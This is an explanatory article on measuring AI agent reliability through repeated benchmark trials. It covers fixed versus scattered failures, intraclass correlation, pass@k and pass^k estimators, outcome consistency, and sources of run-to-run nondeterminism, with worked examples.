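# Fixed and Scattered Failures in AI Agent Benchmarks: What Repeated Trials Show

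## What does it mean for an agent to fail the same tasks every time?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. The model only produces text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The software, called a scaffold or harness, turns that text into actions, such as running commands, opening web pages or changing database records, and returns the results so the model can choose its next step. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and model together. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines its agents the same way. The same model in a different scaffold is therefore a different agent and may fail different tasks.

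Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of predefined tasks with a rule for what counts as success. The widely used SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problem reports from open-source software projects, and an agent solves a task by changing the project's code so that automated tests pass. A program called the grader applies the rule. It usually checks the result at the end of the attempt and ignores the agent's own account. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

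A trial is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a run is one pass over the whole benchmark, with one trial per task. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that most researchers do a single run and publish the fraction of tasks that succeeded. A single run can mislead because the same agent can solve a task in one trial and fail it in the next. The per-task success probability, p, is the chance that a given agent, in a given setup, succeeds in one trial of a given task. Anthropic gives 90% on one task and 50% on another as examples of what to expect. We can't observe p directly, only estimate it from trials. Three successes in five trials suggest a p of about 0.6, but 0.4 and 0.8 are also plausible.

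### Two agents that score 60%

Two imaginary agents both average 60% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Agent F solves the same 60 tasks in every trial and fails the other 40, so its probability of success, p, is 1 on those 60 tasks and 0 on the rest. Agent S has a p of 0.6 on every task. Agent F has only fixed failures, which are on tasks that an agent fails in all or nearly all trials, while Agent S has only scattered failures, which are on tasks that the agent solves in other trials.

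A single run gives only one result per task, so it cannot distinguish Agent F from Agent S. Either agent could have produced any given list of 60 passes and 40 failures. A second run shows the difference, because Agent F scores 60 again and fails the same 40 tasks, as it will on every later run. Agent S's score varies from run to run. If its trials are independent, its run scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and about 19 in 20 fall between 50 and 70 (both figures are derived from the binomial distribution).

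The score is the weaker clue, though. Suppose Agent S scores exactly 60 twice in a row. On average, 24 of the 40 tasks it failed the first time will now pass, and 24 of the 60 it solved will now fail, so nearly half the results will change even though the score doesn't. On a very large benchmark, the score would rarely change much between runs. With 10,000 tasks, Agent S's score would have a standard deviation of only half a point. A steady score is therefore no evidence of fixed failures. Identifying them requires recording the result of every trial and comparing the results for each task.

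*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study published at the machine-learning conference ICML, explains why the difference between fixed and scattered failures matters. Of two models with the same accuracy, one may fail on "a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks" while the other fails on a different subset each run. Developers can debug the fixed subset and can deploy the agent safely behind guardrails that keep it away from tasks it cannot do, but they can do neither when failures are unpredictable. The paper gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that approves a refund in three attempts out of five and denies it in the other two, with the same request and the same policy each time. Two customers in identical circumstances then get opposite answers, and the airline faces a damaged reputation and possibly a lawsuit.

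Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study because capability does not guarantee it when an agent's success rate is below 100%. They are replying to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They accept this for an agent that never fails, since such an agent is trivially consistent, but current agents are well below 100% on realistic tasks.

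This argument is reasoning about deployment rather than an experimental result, and it depends heavily on the word "identifiable". A developer can list the 40 benchmark tasks that Agent F fails, but customers will bring requests that aren't on the list. To build a guardrail, the developer needs to find a feature that the failing tasks share, such as a refund split over two payment methods. Repeated trials narrow the search for that feature but don't identify it. The claim about unpredictable failure seems stronger the more an agent resembles Agent S. If every request carries the same 40% risk, no way of sorting requests will lower the failure rate. One advantage of Agent S is that a second attempt may work.

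Real agents lie between these extremes. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on tasks drawn from scientific software, found both a success and a failure within the first three valid attempts for 28.0% of its combinations of model and task. Gemini had mixed results on 33 of 85 tasks, Kimi on 29, and Astra on only eight. Three attempts also miss many tasks whose outcome is uncertain. A task with a p of 0.9 will show mixed results in only 27% of sets of three trials (derived, again assuming independence), so the true share of combinations with a p strictly between 0 and 1 is probably well above 28%. The same agent can fail some tasks every time and others only sometimes.

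### Fixed for one agent in one setup

A fixed failure belongs to a particular combination of agent, task and setup, and any of the three may be at fault. *PreAct* (2026) studied agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. Four tasks, three from the phone benchmark AndroidWorld and one from the desktop benchmark OSWorld, failed with all five random seeds, both language models (Claude and Gemini), and every tested setting of the guardrails, budgets and verification step. The causes lay in the interface between agent and screen: the status bar gave out-of-date readings, a scrolling gesture did not work on a slider, and the description of the screen that the scaffold passed to the model left out a drawing canvas. A reader who saw only Claude's results might have blamed Claude. A better model would probably have failed too, but repairing the interface might have made all four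 tasks solvable.

Sometimes the task itself is at fault. Anthropic's guide mentions tasks that ask the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for the file in one particular place, so an agent can follow the instructions correctly and still fail. When the strongest models fail a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic considers this more often a sign of a broken task than of an incapable agent.

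While building *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) ran each retail task more than 40 times with one agent and checked every task with few or no successes for ambiguous instructions. So when an agent always fails a task, the cause still has to be diagnosed, and it may not be a missing ability.

### Why identical trials end differently

Token sampling is the most familiar source of variation. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a greater chance, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. In a chat, a different draw may change only the phrasing. But an agent works in a loop, and at each step the model continues from a text that includes everything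 it has written so far and every tool result. Opening one file before another can therefore lead to a different theory of the bug and a different repair. Bjarnason and colleagues found that trials of the same task often diverge very early.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that most tasks have a consensus way of using the tools, which successful runs share across models, and that random sampling makes capable agents drift away from it. The drift is gradual and does not come from a single early mistake. On tasks the agent always completed, it kept to the consensus path with little variation. Adherence varied most on tasks it sometimes completed. Variation on tasks it always failed fell in between, which the paper interprets as the agent consistently taking a wrong path. The causal part of the claim assumes that the randomness of a run is unrelated to anything else that affects its success.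 Gradual drift is compatible with early divergence, since two trials can differ in wording from the first minute and remain equally close to a solution for a long time.

Some variation between runs remains even at temperature 0, which removes the random draw, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. The resulting rounding makes a long sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that adds 10^20 to 0.1 and then subtracts 10^20 returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts the two large numbers from each other first. A language model performs enormous numbers of such sums for every token. The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show one such tie in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one answer, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another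 answer to the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts diverged from there.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how common it is for a model to answer the same request differently. He sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

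The two groups disagree about the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues point to the parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU), which can combine numbers in varying orders. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for the ordinary operation of a language model, because the same calculation on the same batch of requests gives the same result every time. It attributes the variation to batch size. A server processes many users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The experiment supports this account well, because all 1,000 texts came out identical once He had replaced the relevant routines with versions whose results do not depend on batch size. The replacements are slower. In a separate speed test, a job that took 26 seconds with the default software took 42 with the improved deterministic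 version.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how the rounding affects scores. They ran four small models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the twelve combinations of 9 percentage points with 16-bit numbers and zero with the more precise 32-bit format. For most other pairs of model and test, the standard deviation with 16-bit numbers was between 1 and 5 points. The models gave single answers to mathematics and programming questions, without tools. Bjarnason and colleagues tested agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores still varied between runs at temperature 0.

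To study this leftover variation, Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it and ran every task five times, so that any difference between runs at temperature 0 had to come from something other than sampling. They concede that this may make the agents look better than they would in use, since a developer who wants the highest accuracy may need a higher temperature. Reasoning models do not let the user choose a temperature, so for those they kept the provider's defaults.

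Much of the remaining variation comes from outside the model. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list what can vary in each part of an evaluation, from ambiguous task instructions to slow or unstable web services and rules for retrying a failed call. They say benchmarks seldom quantify any of it. An agent that searches the live web may find a page one day and get an error message the next. Over months, the outside software that a task depends on also changes. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, count this among the defects that agent benchmarks accumulate after release. If an agent solves a task in spring and fails it in autumn, the task may have changed, so repeated trials should be run close together in time.

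In conversational benchmarks, the other speaker varies too. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer. Its instructions for a given task are the same in every trial. For example, one set describes a sad shopper who says very little and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The database also responds the same way every time, and the grader compares its final state with the only correct one. But the customer's sentences are sampled, just as the agent's are. The 2025 paper *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* treats this as a main difficulty of the benchmark, because both the user's messages and the agent's replies can differ from run to run. Some scattered failures on τ-bench may therefore begin with a customer phrasing the request badly in that trial.

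When a benchmark has time limits, an agent's speed can determine whether it passes a task. Mustahsan and colleagues allowed 120 seconds per question and counted a timeout as a wrong answer, reasoning that a user would experience it as one. An agent that usually needs 110 seconds will then fail whenever the service is a little slow. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks such as building an operating-system kernel from source, has new limits on time, processor and memory. Its maintainers report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, and therefore less measurement noise.

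The grader can also be inconsistent. Code that compares two databases gives the same verdict each time, but many tasks have no single correct output, so evaluators often ask another language model to judge. Anthropic lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of such graders, which means the same answer might pass one time and fail the next. Evaluators could detect this by grading one saved answer several times, without the expense of running the agent again.

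All of these sources affect p, so it describes an agent in its setup, not a model in isolation. If an agent's failures scatter, the agent may be erratic, or it may be consistent but depend on an erratic website.

### Repeating a trial and changing it

Experimenters introduce some differences between trials deliberately. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish consistency, which is whether an agent behaves alike under identical conditions, from robustness, which is whether it still performs well when conditions change. To test robustness, they had a language model write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. They also made tool calls and other services fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats that the agent's tools used. An agent that books the right flight when a user asks for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM" has a robustness problem. Its results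 may still be perfectly repeatable, with a success probability p of 1 for the first wording and 0 for the second.

A trial with a different memory limit is also a trial in a different setup, with its own p. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure configuration can shift coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes by more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard. If an agent always solves a task when it has ample memory and never when memory is short, pooling trials from both setups will produce a mix of successes and failures. The failures will then look scattered, even though the agent fails the task every time under the tighter limit.

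Repeated trials can be hard to tell apart from robustness tests. The simulated customers of τ-bench reword their requests in every trial, which looks much like the paraphrases in the Princeton robustness test. But τ-bench generates the customer's words in the same way each time, so its trials repeat one procedure, random parts included, whereas a robustness test replaces one procedure with another. Batch size and GPU type can be part of the setup or a source of chance, depending on who runs the test. A laboratory with its own machines can hold them constant, but a researcher who rents a model over the internet usually cannot and has to count them as chance.

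## How do repeated trials measure whether failures are fixed or scattered?

Repeating every task several times produces a grid of results, with a row for each task and a column for each trial. If all trials ran under the same setup, their order doesn't matter, so each row reduces to a count of successes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses these counts to separate the tasks an agent solves in every trial from those it solves inconsistently.

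Suppose three imaginary agents each attempt the same ten tasks five times, with these numbers of successes:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Agent B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| Agent C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Each agent succeeds in 30 of its 50 trials, so all three have a mean success rate, m, of 0.6 and would tie on a leaderboard. (The other figures for these agents follow from the table by arithmetic.)

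Agent A shows, on a smaller scale, the same pattern as Agent F, which failed the same tasks in every run. Agent B solved task 1 every time and task 10 only once, but luck alone could account for the whole spread in its results, even if the tasks were equally difficult for it. If an agent had a p of exactly 0.6 on all ten tasks, five trials of each would on average leave 0.8 tasks with five successes, 2.6 with four, 3.5 with three, 2.3 with two and 0.8 with one. Agent B's counts are close to these, at 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1. Agent C is a mixture, with four tasks it always solves, two it never solves and four it solves only some of the time.

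### Splitting the variance

Each trial scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For a trial picked at random from the whole grid, the mean score is m and the variance is m(1−m), which is 0.24 for all three agents. The agents differ in where this variance comes from, but the total cannot show that because it depends only on the mean.

For a single task with success probability p, the variance of a trial's score is p(1−p). It is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. The average of p(1−p) over all tasks is the within-task variance. The variance of p itself, from one task to another, is the between-task variance. Together they make up the total:

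m(1−m) = between-task variance + within-task variance

The between-task variance equals the average of p² minus m², and the within-task variance equals m minus the average of p². When we add them, the average of p² cancels, leaving the total variance, m − m². This is the law of total variance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) bases its treatment of agent benchmarks on this law.

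The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-task share of the total:

ICC = between-task variance / m(1−m)

Mustahsan and colleagues took this measure from psychometrics and medicine, where researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements of the same person agree. For agents, an ICC of 1 means that each task either always succeeds or always fails. An ICC of 0 means that p is the same on every task, so knowing which tasks failed last time doesn't help predict which will fail next.

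The formula needs care with real data because the table contains observed success rates, not true values of p. Milletarì and Kundu point out that tasks with identical probabilities will still show different success rates after a limited number of attempts. Agent B's observed rates range from 1.0 to 0.2 and have a variance of 0.048. Dividing by 0.24 would give an ICC of 0.2, even though its results look like those of an agent that is equally likely to succeed on every task.

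The remedy is to subtract an unbiased estimate of the within-task part from the total. For a task with c successes in n trials, the unbiased estimate of p(1−p) is c(n−c) divided by n(n−1). Dividing by n² instead biases the estimate downward. For a task with three successes in five trials, the unbiased estimate is 6/20, or 0.30. This is above 0.25, the highest possible value of p(1−p), because estimates for single tasks are rough, but their errors tend to cancel when averaged across tasks.

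The within-task variance, averaged over the ten tasks, is 0 for Agent A, 0.24 for Agent B and 0.12 for Agent C, so their ICCs are 1, 0 and 0.5.

Mustahsan and colleagues' published formula corrects the within-task variance but calculates the between-task variance directly from the observed rates, which would give Agent B an inflated ICC of 0.18. The inflation shrinks as the number of trials grows, but anyone comparing ICCs from different papers should check which version of the formula each paper used.

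### pass@k and pass^k

Many benchmark papers report two other statistics based on repeated trials. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of an agent's k trials on a task succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. For a task where each trial succeeds with probability p, these are 1 − (1−p)^k and p^k, and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary mean success rate.

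The older metric, pass@k, comes from research on code generation. Yao and colleagues explain that it suits tasks with a reliable check, because nine bad programs do little harm if unit tests can pick out the one correct program among ten. A customer-service agent doesn't get a second chance with a customer, so the researchers introduced pass^k in the τ-bench paper to measure whether the agent gets the same request right every time.

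Their paper gives unbiased estimators for both, from c successes in n trials:

pass^k = average over tasks of (c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

Here "n choose k" is the number of groups of k trials that one can pick from n. The pass^k estimator is the share of those groups in which every trial succeeded. For example, five trials of a task form ten pairs. If three of the trials succeeded, three pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. One pair contains two failures and the other nine contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9.

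Squaring the observed success rate gives 0.36 instead of 0.3. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the extra 0.06 arises because squaring is equivalent to drawing the two trials with replacement, which sometimes pairs a trial with itself, and the two outcomes in such a pair always match. On average, raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates pass^k for every task whose outcome is uncertain, whenever k is greater than 1.

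The unbiased estimates for the three agents are:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, pass^k | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agent B, pass^k | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Agent C, pass^k | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Agent A, pass@k | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agent B, pass@k | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Agent C, pass@k | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

As k grows, Agent A's pass^k and pass@k stay the same, Agent B's move apart quickly, and Agent C's level off. In the long run, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks that the agent always solves, and pass@k rises towards the share that it can solve at all. The remaining tasks have a p of zero and are fixed failures in the strictest sense. Five trials are too few to identify these tasks with certainty, because Agent C's two unsolved tasks might have a p of 0.1 and have failed every time by chance.

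The mean m alone is also not enough to calculate pass^k reliably. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models an agent's attempt as a chain of random steps, shows that pass^k is exactly R^k if every trial has the same chance of success, R. If the chance varies with something that repeated trials share, such as the difficulty of the task, pass^k is at least R^k and usually more, where R is the average chance. Raising m to the power k therefore treats every agent as if it were Agent B. For Agent C, this gives 0.6^5, or about 0.08, but its pass^5 is 0.40.

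These bounds tie pass^2 to the ICC. For an agent with a mean of 0.6, the true pass^2 lies between 0.36, if all tasks have the same p, and 0.60, if all tasks are certain one way or the other. Agent C's 0.48 is exactly halfway, and its ICC is 0.5. This holds in general:

pass^1 − pass^2 = average of p − average of p² = average of p(1−p)

The drop from pass^1 to pass^2 is the within-task variance, which is also the chance that, of two trials of the same task, the first succeeds and the second fails. If a paper reports only pass^1 and pass^2, a reader can still calculate the ICC as (pass^2 − m²) / (m − m²), where m is pass^1. The rise from pass@1 to pass@2 gives the same within-task variance, because a failure followed by a success is as likely as a success followed by a failure.

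The within-task variance also determines how much a benchmark score varies from run to run. A run's score is the sum of its outcomes divided by the number of tasks, N. If the trials are independent, the variance of the sum is the sum of p(1−p) over the tasks, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². The variance of the score is therefore the within-task variance divided by N. With ten tasks, the standard deviation of the score is 11 percentage points for Agent C, 15.5 for Agent B and zero for Agent A. Between-task variance doesn't affect this variation, because every run contains the same tasks. It matters only if one treats those tasks as a sample from a larger population.

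Failures on different tasks are not always independent. If a search service goes down for an hour, it may cause a dozen tasks to fail in one run and none in the next, and the scores will then vary more than the formula predicts. With enough runs, evaluators can compare the observed variance with the expected variance, and a large excess suggests a shared cause.

### When one trial fails, how likely is the next to fail?

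The repeat-failure rate is a more concrete measure than the ICC. It is the chance that, after a failed trial, the agent would fail the same task again on another try.

In the table, Agent C has 20 failures. Ten are on tasks 9 and 10, where all four other trials of the same task also failed. Six are on tasks 7 and 8, where two of the other four failed, and four are on tasks 5 and 6, where one of the other four failed. Averaged over the 20 failures, the share of other trials that also failed is (10 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25) / 20, or 0.7. The same calculation gives 1 for Agent A and 0.4 for Agent B, the same rate as Agent S in the earlier example.

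A short derivation connects this rate to the ICC. The chance that two trials of a random task both fail is the average of (1−p)². This equals (1−m)² plus the between-task variance, because 1−p varies from task to task exactly as much as p does. Dividing by the chance that the first trial fails, 1−m, gives

repeat-failure rate = (1−m) + between-task variance / (1−m)

The between-task variance is ICC × m(1−m), so the last term is ICC × m. Rearranged, the formula becomes

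repeat-failure rate = ICC + (1−ICC) × (1−m)

For Agent C, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which matches the count. It is as if the next trial repeats the earlier failure with probability ICC and otherwise fails at the agent's average rate.

A repeat-failure rate has to be compared with the mean failure rate. An agent that fails 90% of the time on every task has a repeat-failure rate of 0.9, even though its failures are entirely scattered. An agent that fails only 5% of the time and has an ICC of 0.5 has a lower repeat-failure rate, about 0.53, but its failures are much more concentrated on particular tasks. If the repeat-failure rate equals the mean failure rate, knowing which tasks failed does not help predict which will fail next.

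The lottery is only one way to read the formula, and an ICC of 0.5 does not mean that half of the failures are fixed. A hypothetical Agent D has a p of 0.95 on five tasks and 0.25 on the other five. Its mean is 0.6, its ICC is 0.51 and its repeat-failure rate is 0.71, almost the same as Agent C's. But Agent D can solve every task. Given 20 attempts at each, it would solve nearly all of them at least once (its pass@20 is above 0.99), whereas Agent C's pass@20 would still be 0.8 if its two unsolved tasks really have a p of zero.

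The ICC and pass^2 depend only on the mean and variance of p, and many different sets of tasks have the same mean and variance. Finding out how many failures are fixed, and on which tasks, requires the counts for each task.

### Outcome consistency and its limit

Rabanser and colleagues use another score, outcome consistency. For each task they take (2p−1)², which is 1 when p is 0 or 1 and falls to 0 when p is one half, and then average over the tasks. A little algebra shows that (2p−1)² = 1 − 4p(1−p). Outcome consistency is therefore the within-task variance turned upside down and stretched to run from 0 to 1:

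outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × within-task variance

When within-task variances are calculated with the unbiased estimator, Agent A scores 1, Agent B 0.04 and Agent C 0.52. Rabanser and colleagues instead put the observed success rates directly into the formula. With only five trials, this would raise Agent B's score to 0.23 and Agent C's to 0.62.

According to their appendix, the score separates random unreliability from overall capability. It works well in their example of an agent with 60% accuracy, where the score is 1 if all failures are fixed and 0.04 if all are scattered.

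Outcome consistency distinguishes fixed from scattered failures much less well for a strong agent. Suppose an agent has a 0.95 probability of success on every task. Its failures are entirely scattered, so the ICC is 0 and a task that has just failed is no more likely than any other to fail again. Its outcome consistency is still (2 × 0.95 − 1)², or 0.81. An agent with the same accuracy whose failures all fall on the same 5% of tasks scores 1. At this accuracy, the whole range from entirely scattered to entirely fixed failures takes up only the top fifth of the scale.

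The problem is the divisor. Rabanser and colleagues describe the score as normalized by the largest variance possible "at a given accuracy level", which would be m(1−m). Their formula instead divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any accuracy. The two are equal only when m is 0.5. The acknowledgements mention that an earlier preprint miscalculated outcome consistency and that the mistake has been corrected, so the description may be older than the formula.

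Anyone who knows the mean can repair the score. For a given m, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2m−1)², the value when every task has the same p. Rescaling the distance between this floor and 1 gives

(outcome consistency − (2m−1)²) / (1 − (2m−1)²) = ICC

To check this, we can substitute 1 − 4 × within-task variance for outcome consistency and 1 − 4m(1−m) for (2m−1)². The ones and fours cancel, leaving 1 minus the within-task share of total variance, which is the ICC. Agent C's outcome consistency of 0.52, with a floor of 0.04, gives (0.52 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) = 0.48 / 0.96 = 0.5.

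Outcome consistency is still a reasonable measure of what a user experiences. Someone who relies on an agent with a p of 0.95 can predict almost every outcome by guessing that the agent will succeed. But the score depends on accuracy as well as the pattern of failures. If an agent's p rises from 0.6 to 0.95 on every task, its outcome consistency rises from 0.04 to 0.81, even though its failures remain as scattered as before.

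### What a low ICC can mean

The ICC has the opposite weakness. It describes the pattern of failures on one set of tasks, but readers can easily mistake it for an assessment of the agent itself.

Mustahsan and colleagues use conventional bands from measurement research, which rate an ICC of 0.75 or above as good reliability, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate, and anything lower as poor. They add that a value below 0.50 can occur either because the agent is highly inconsistent or because the tasks don't differ enough in difficulty. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has an ICC of 0 and a within-task variance of 0.09. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and has a 50% chance on each of the rest has a higher ICC, 0.33, even though it is more erratic, with a within-task variance of 0.125.

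Changing the benchmark can therefore change the ICC without any change in the agent. If someone added ten broken, unsolvable tasks to Agent B's original ten, its ICC would rise from 0 to 0.43. The higher figure would be correct, because most of Agent B's failures would now recur on the same tasks, but the agent would perform the same on the original ten. Benchmark designers often remove tasks that are too easy or too hard to distinguish between models. This narrows the range of difficulty and tends to lower the ICC of any agent they test.

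ICC comparisons are safest between agents with the same mean accuracy. Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of two evaluations with 73% accuracy, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30, and conclude that the agent in the first is far more consistent. Equal accuracy means equal total variance, so a higher ICC must mean lower within-task variance. Calculated from the published accuracy and ICC, the within-task variances are about 0.07 and 0.14, and the repeat-failure rates are roughly 0.75 and 0.49. If the means differ, a higher ICC doesn't necessarily mean lower within-task variance, so the variances have to be compared directly.

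A high ICC doesn't show whether the difficult tasks are difficult for every agent or only for this one. Evaluators can find out by running several agents on the same tasks. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, splits the variance of its scores into four parts: differences between scenarios (its name for tasks) that hold across all models, average differences between models, the interaction between models and scenarios, and noise from trial to trial. The interaction is large when particular models struggle with particular scenarios. A task that all the agents fail contributes mainly to the scenario part and may well be broken. If only one agent consistently fails a task, that failure contributes mainly to the interaction, and a weakness in that agent is the more likely explanation.

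### Scores with partial credit

So far every trial has either passed or failed, but many graders also give partial credit. Mustahsan and colleagues seem too cautious when they say, in their limitations, that their ICC analysis assumes binary scoring and would need reformulating for partial credit. The statistical model in their own appendix treats each score as an overall mean plus a task effect and random error, both normally distributed. That model fits continuous scores better than zeros and ones. Milletarì and Kundu state that the variance split extends to any score with finite variance.

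When scores can take values other than 0 and 1, evaluators calculate each task's mean score and the variance of its scores around that mean. The average of those variances is the within-task variance, and the variance of the true task means is the between-task variance. As before, the observed means vary more than the true means, so their variance needs correcting. The total variance is no longer m(1−m), so evaluators have to estimate it from the scores. They also have to decide which scores count as a success before they can calculate pass^2 or the repeat-failure rate.

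Evaluators handle partial credit incorrectly when they put the number of unit tests passed into the pass@k formula in place of the number of successful trials. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) illustrates the error with two programs that each pass 40% of their tests, one passing four of ten and the other two of five. The misused formula gives a pass@5 of 0.976 for the first and 1.0 for the second, only because they have different numbers of tests. Each program is also a single trial. Its tests all examine the same code, so they are not independent attempts at the task, and adding more of them cannot show whether the agent would write a better program next time.

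When scores have no lower limit, one very bad trial can outweigh all the others in the variance. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave a coding agent scientific tasks that required it to find and operate a specialist model. In one task the agent estimated the redshift of galaxies from images, and the grader scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Worse predictions can push R² far below zero. If four trials scored 0.7 and a fifth scored −3 because the agent prepared the images wrongly, the variance would be about 2.7 even though four of the five scores were identical, because variance squares each score's distance from the mean.

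Wiedmann and colleagues therefore analyze the scores in two steps. They first record whether each completed run clears a hurdle, meaning that it beats a trivial answer by a set margin. For the redshift task, this required an R² above 0.25. They then calculate the ICC among only the runs that cleared the hurdle. Their ICC compares configurations of the agent rather than tasks. On each of four tasks, they ran 432 combinations of settings five times each, varying settings such as the model, the time limit and the amount of information supplied. A low ICC therefore means that the settings explain little of the variation in scores. The method would also work for a grid of tasks. The hurdle results would show whether outright failures recur on the same tasks, and the ICC would show whether the quality of the remaining attempts is repeatable.

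Across the three tasks that Wiedmann and colleagues pooled, differences between configurations explained 39.4% of the variance among all completed runs and 46.1% among those that cleared the hurdle. This fits their explanation that rare, severe failures inflate the variance within a configuration. The effect was less uniform on individual tasks. The share of variance explained by differences between configurations (the ICC) fell from 45.7% to 35.2% for predicting how RNA folds, and from 29.4% to 6.9% for a set of astronomy questions. Some configurations probably failed the hurdle much more often than others, so removing the failures also removed a real difference between configurations. Wiedmann and colleagues acknowledge that choosing runs by their outcome can bias the estimate, and they report both versions. Neither version includes the 19.3% of runs that ran out of time before submitting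 an answer, because those runs have no score.

They also apply outcome consistency to the hurdle results, and their figures show that this score can mislead when nearly all runs pass. On a task that involved classifying DNA sequences, only 0.5% of completed runs failed the hurdle, and outcome consistency was 0.986. On the redshift task, 53.8% failed, and outcome consistency was 0.727. But because the DNA task had so few failures, its floor is already 0.980, while the redshift task's floor is near zero. Rescaling to account for these floors gives an ICC of roughly 0.3 for the DNA task and about 0.73 for the redshift task (both calculated from the published figures). Because those figures are rounded, the DNA value could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.4, and having at most five runs per configuration pushes both estimates up. Even so, the redshift task has the higher ICC, which means its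 failures were concentrated in particular configurations, while the few on the DNA task were more scattered.

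## What have experiments with repeated trials found?

### How far scores move between identical runs

Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran SWE-bench Verified 120 times to find out how much a published score depends on which run it comes from. They combined three models with two scaffolds to make six agents. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger model built for coding. One scaffold, nano-agent, is minimal, and the researchers wrote it themselves, so no model could have encountered it in training. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train their model. Each agent made ten runs at its recommended temperature and ten at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 trials.

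An agent's best and worst runs under the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation of its score was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. A team that published the worst of these runs as a baseline and the best as the result of a new method would report a five-point improvement without changing anything.

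With the temperature set to 0, the standard deviation stayed the same for two agents and rose for the other four, although one would expect it to fall when random sampling is removed. The rises may be due to chance, because ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, and even the largest proportional rise, from 0.7 to 1.2 points, is not statistically significant by itself (own calculation).

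The change also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 34.4% to 19.2% on R2E-Gym and from 31.4% to 20.4% on nano-agent, while Devstral-2's averages barely moved. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore measure a weaker agent whose scores vary just as much.

### When trials diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trials of the same task to find the first token at which the two texts differed. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median was the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the ninth and the 32nd, respectively. Temperature 0 delayed the divergence but did not prevent it, and trials typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

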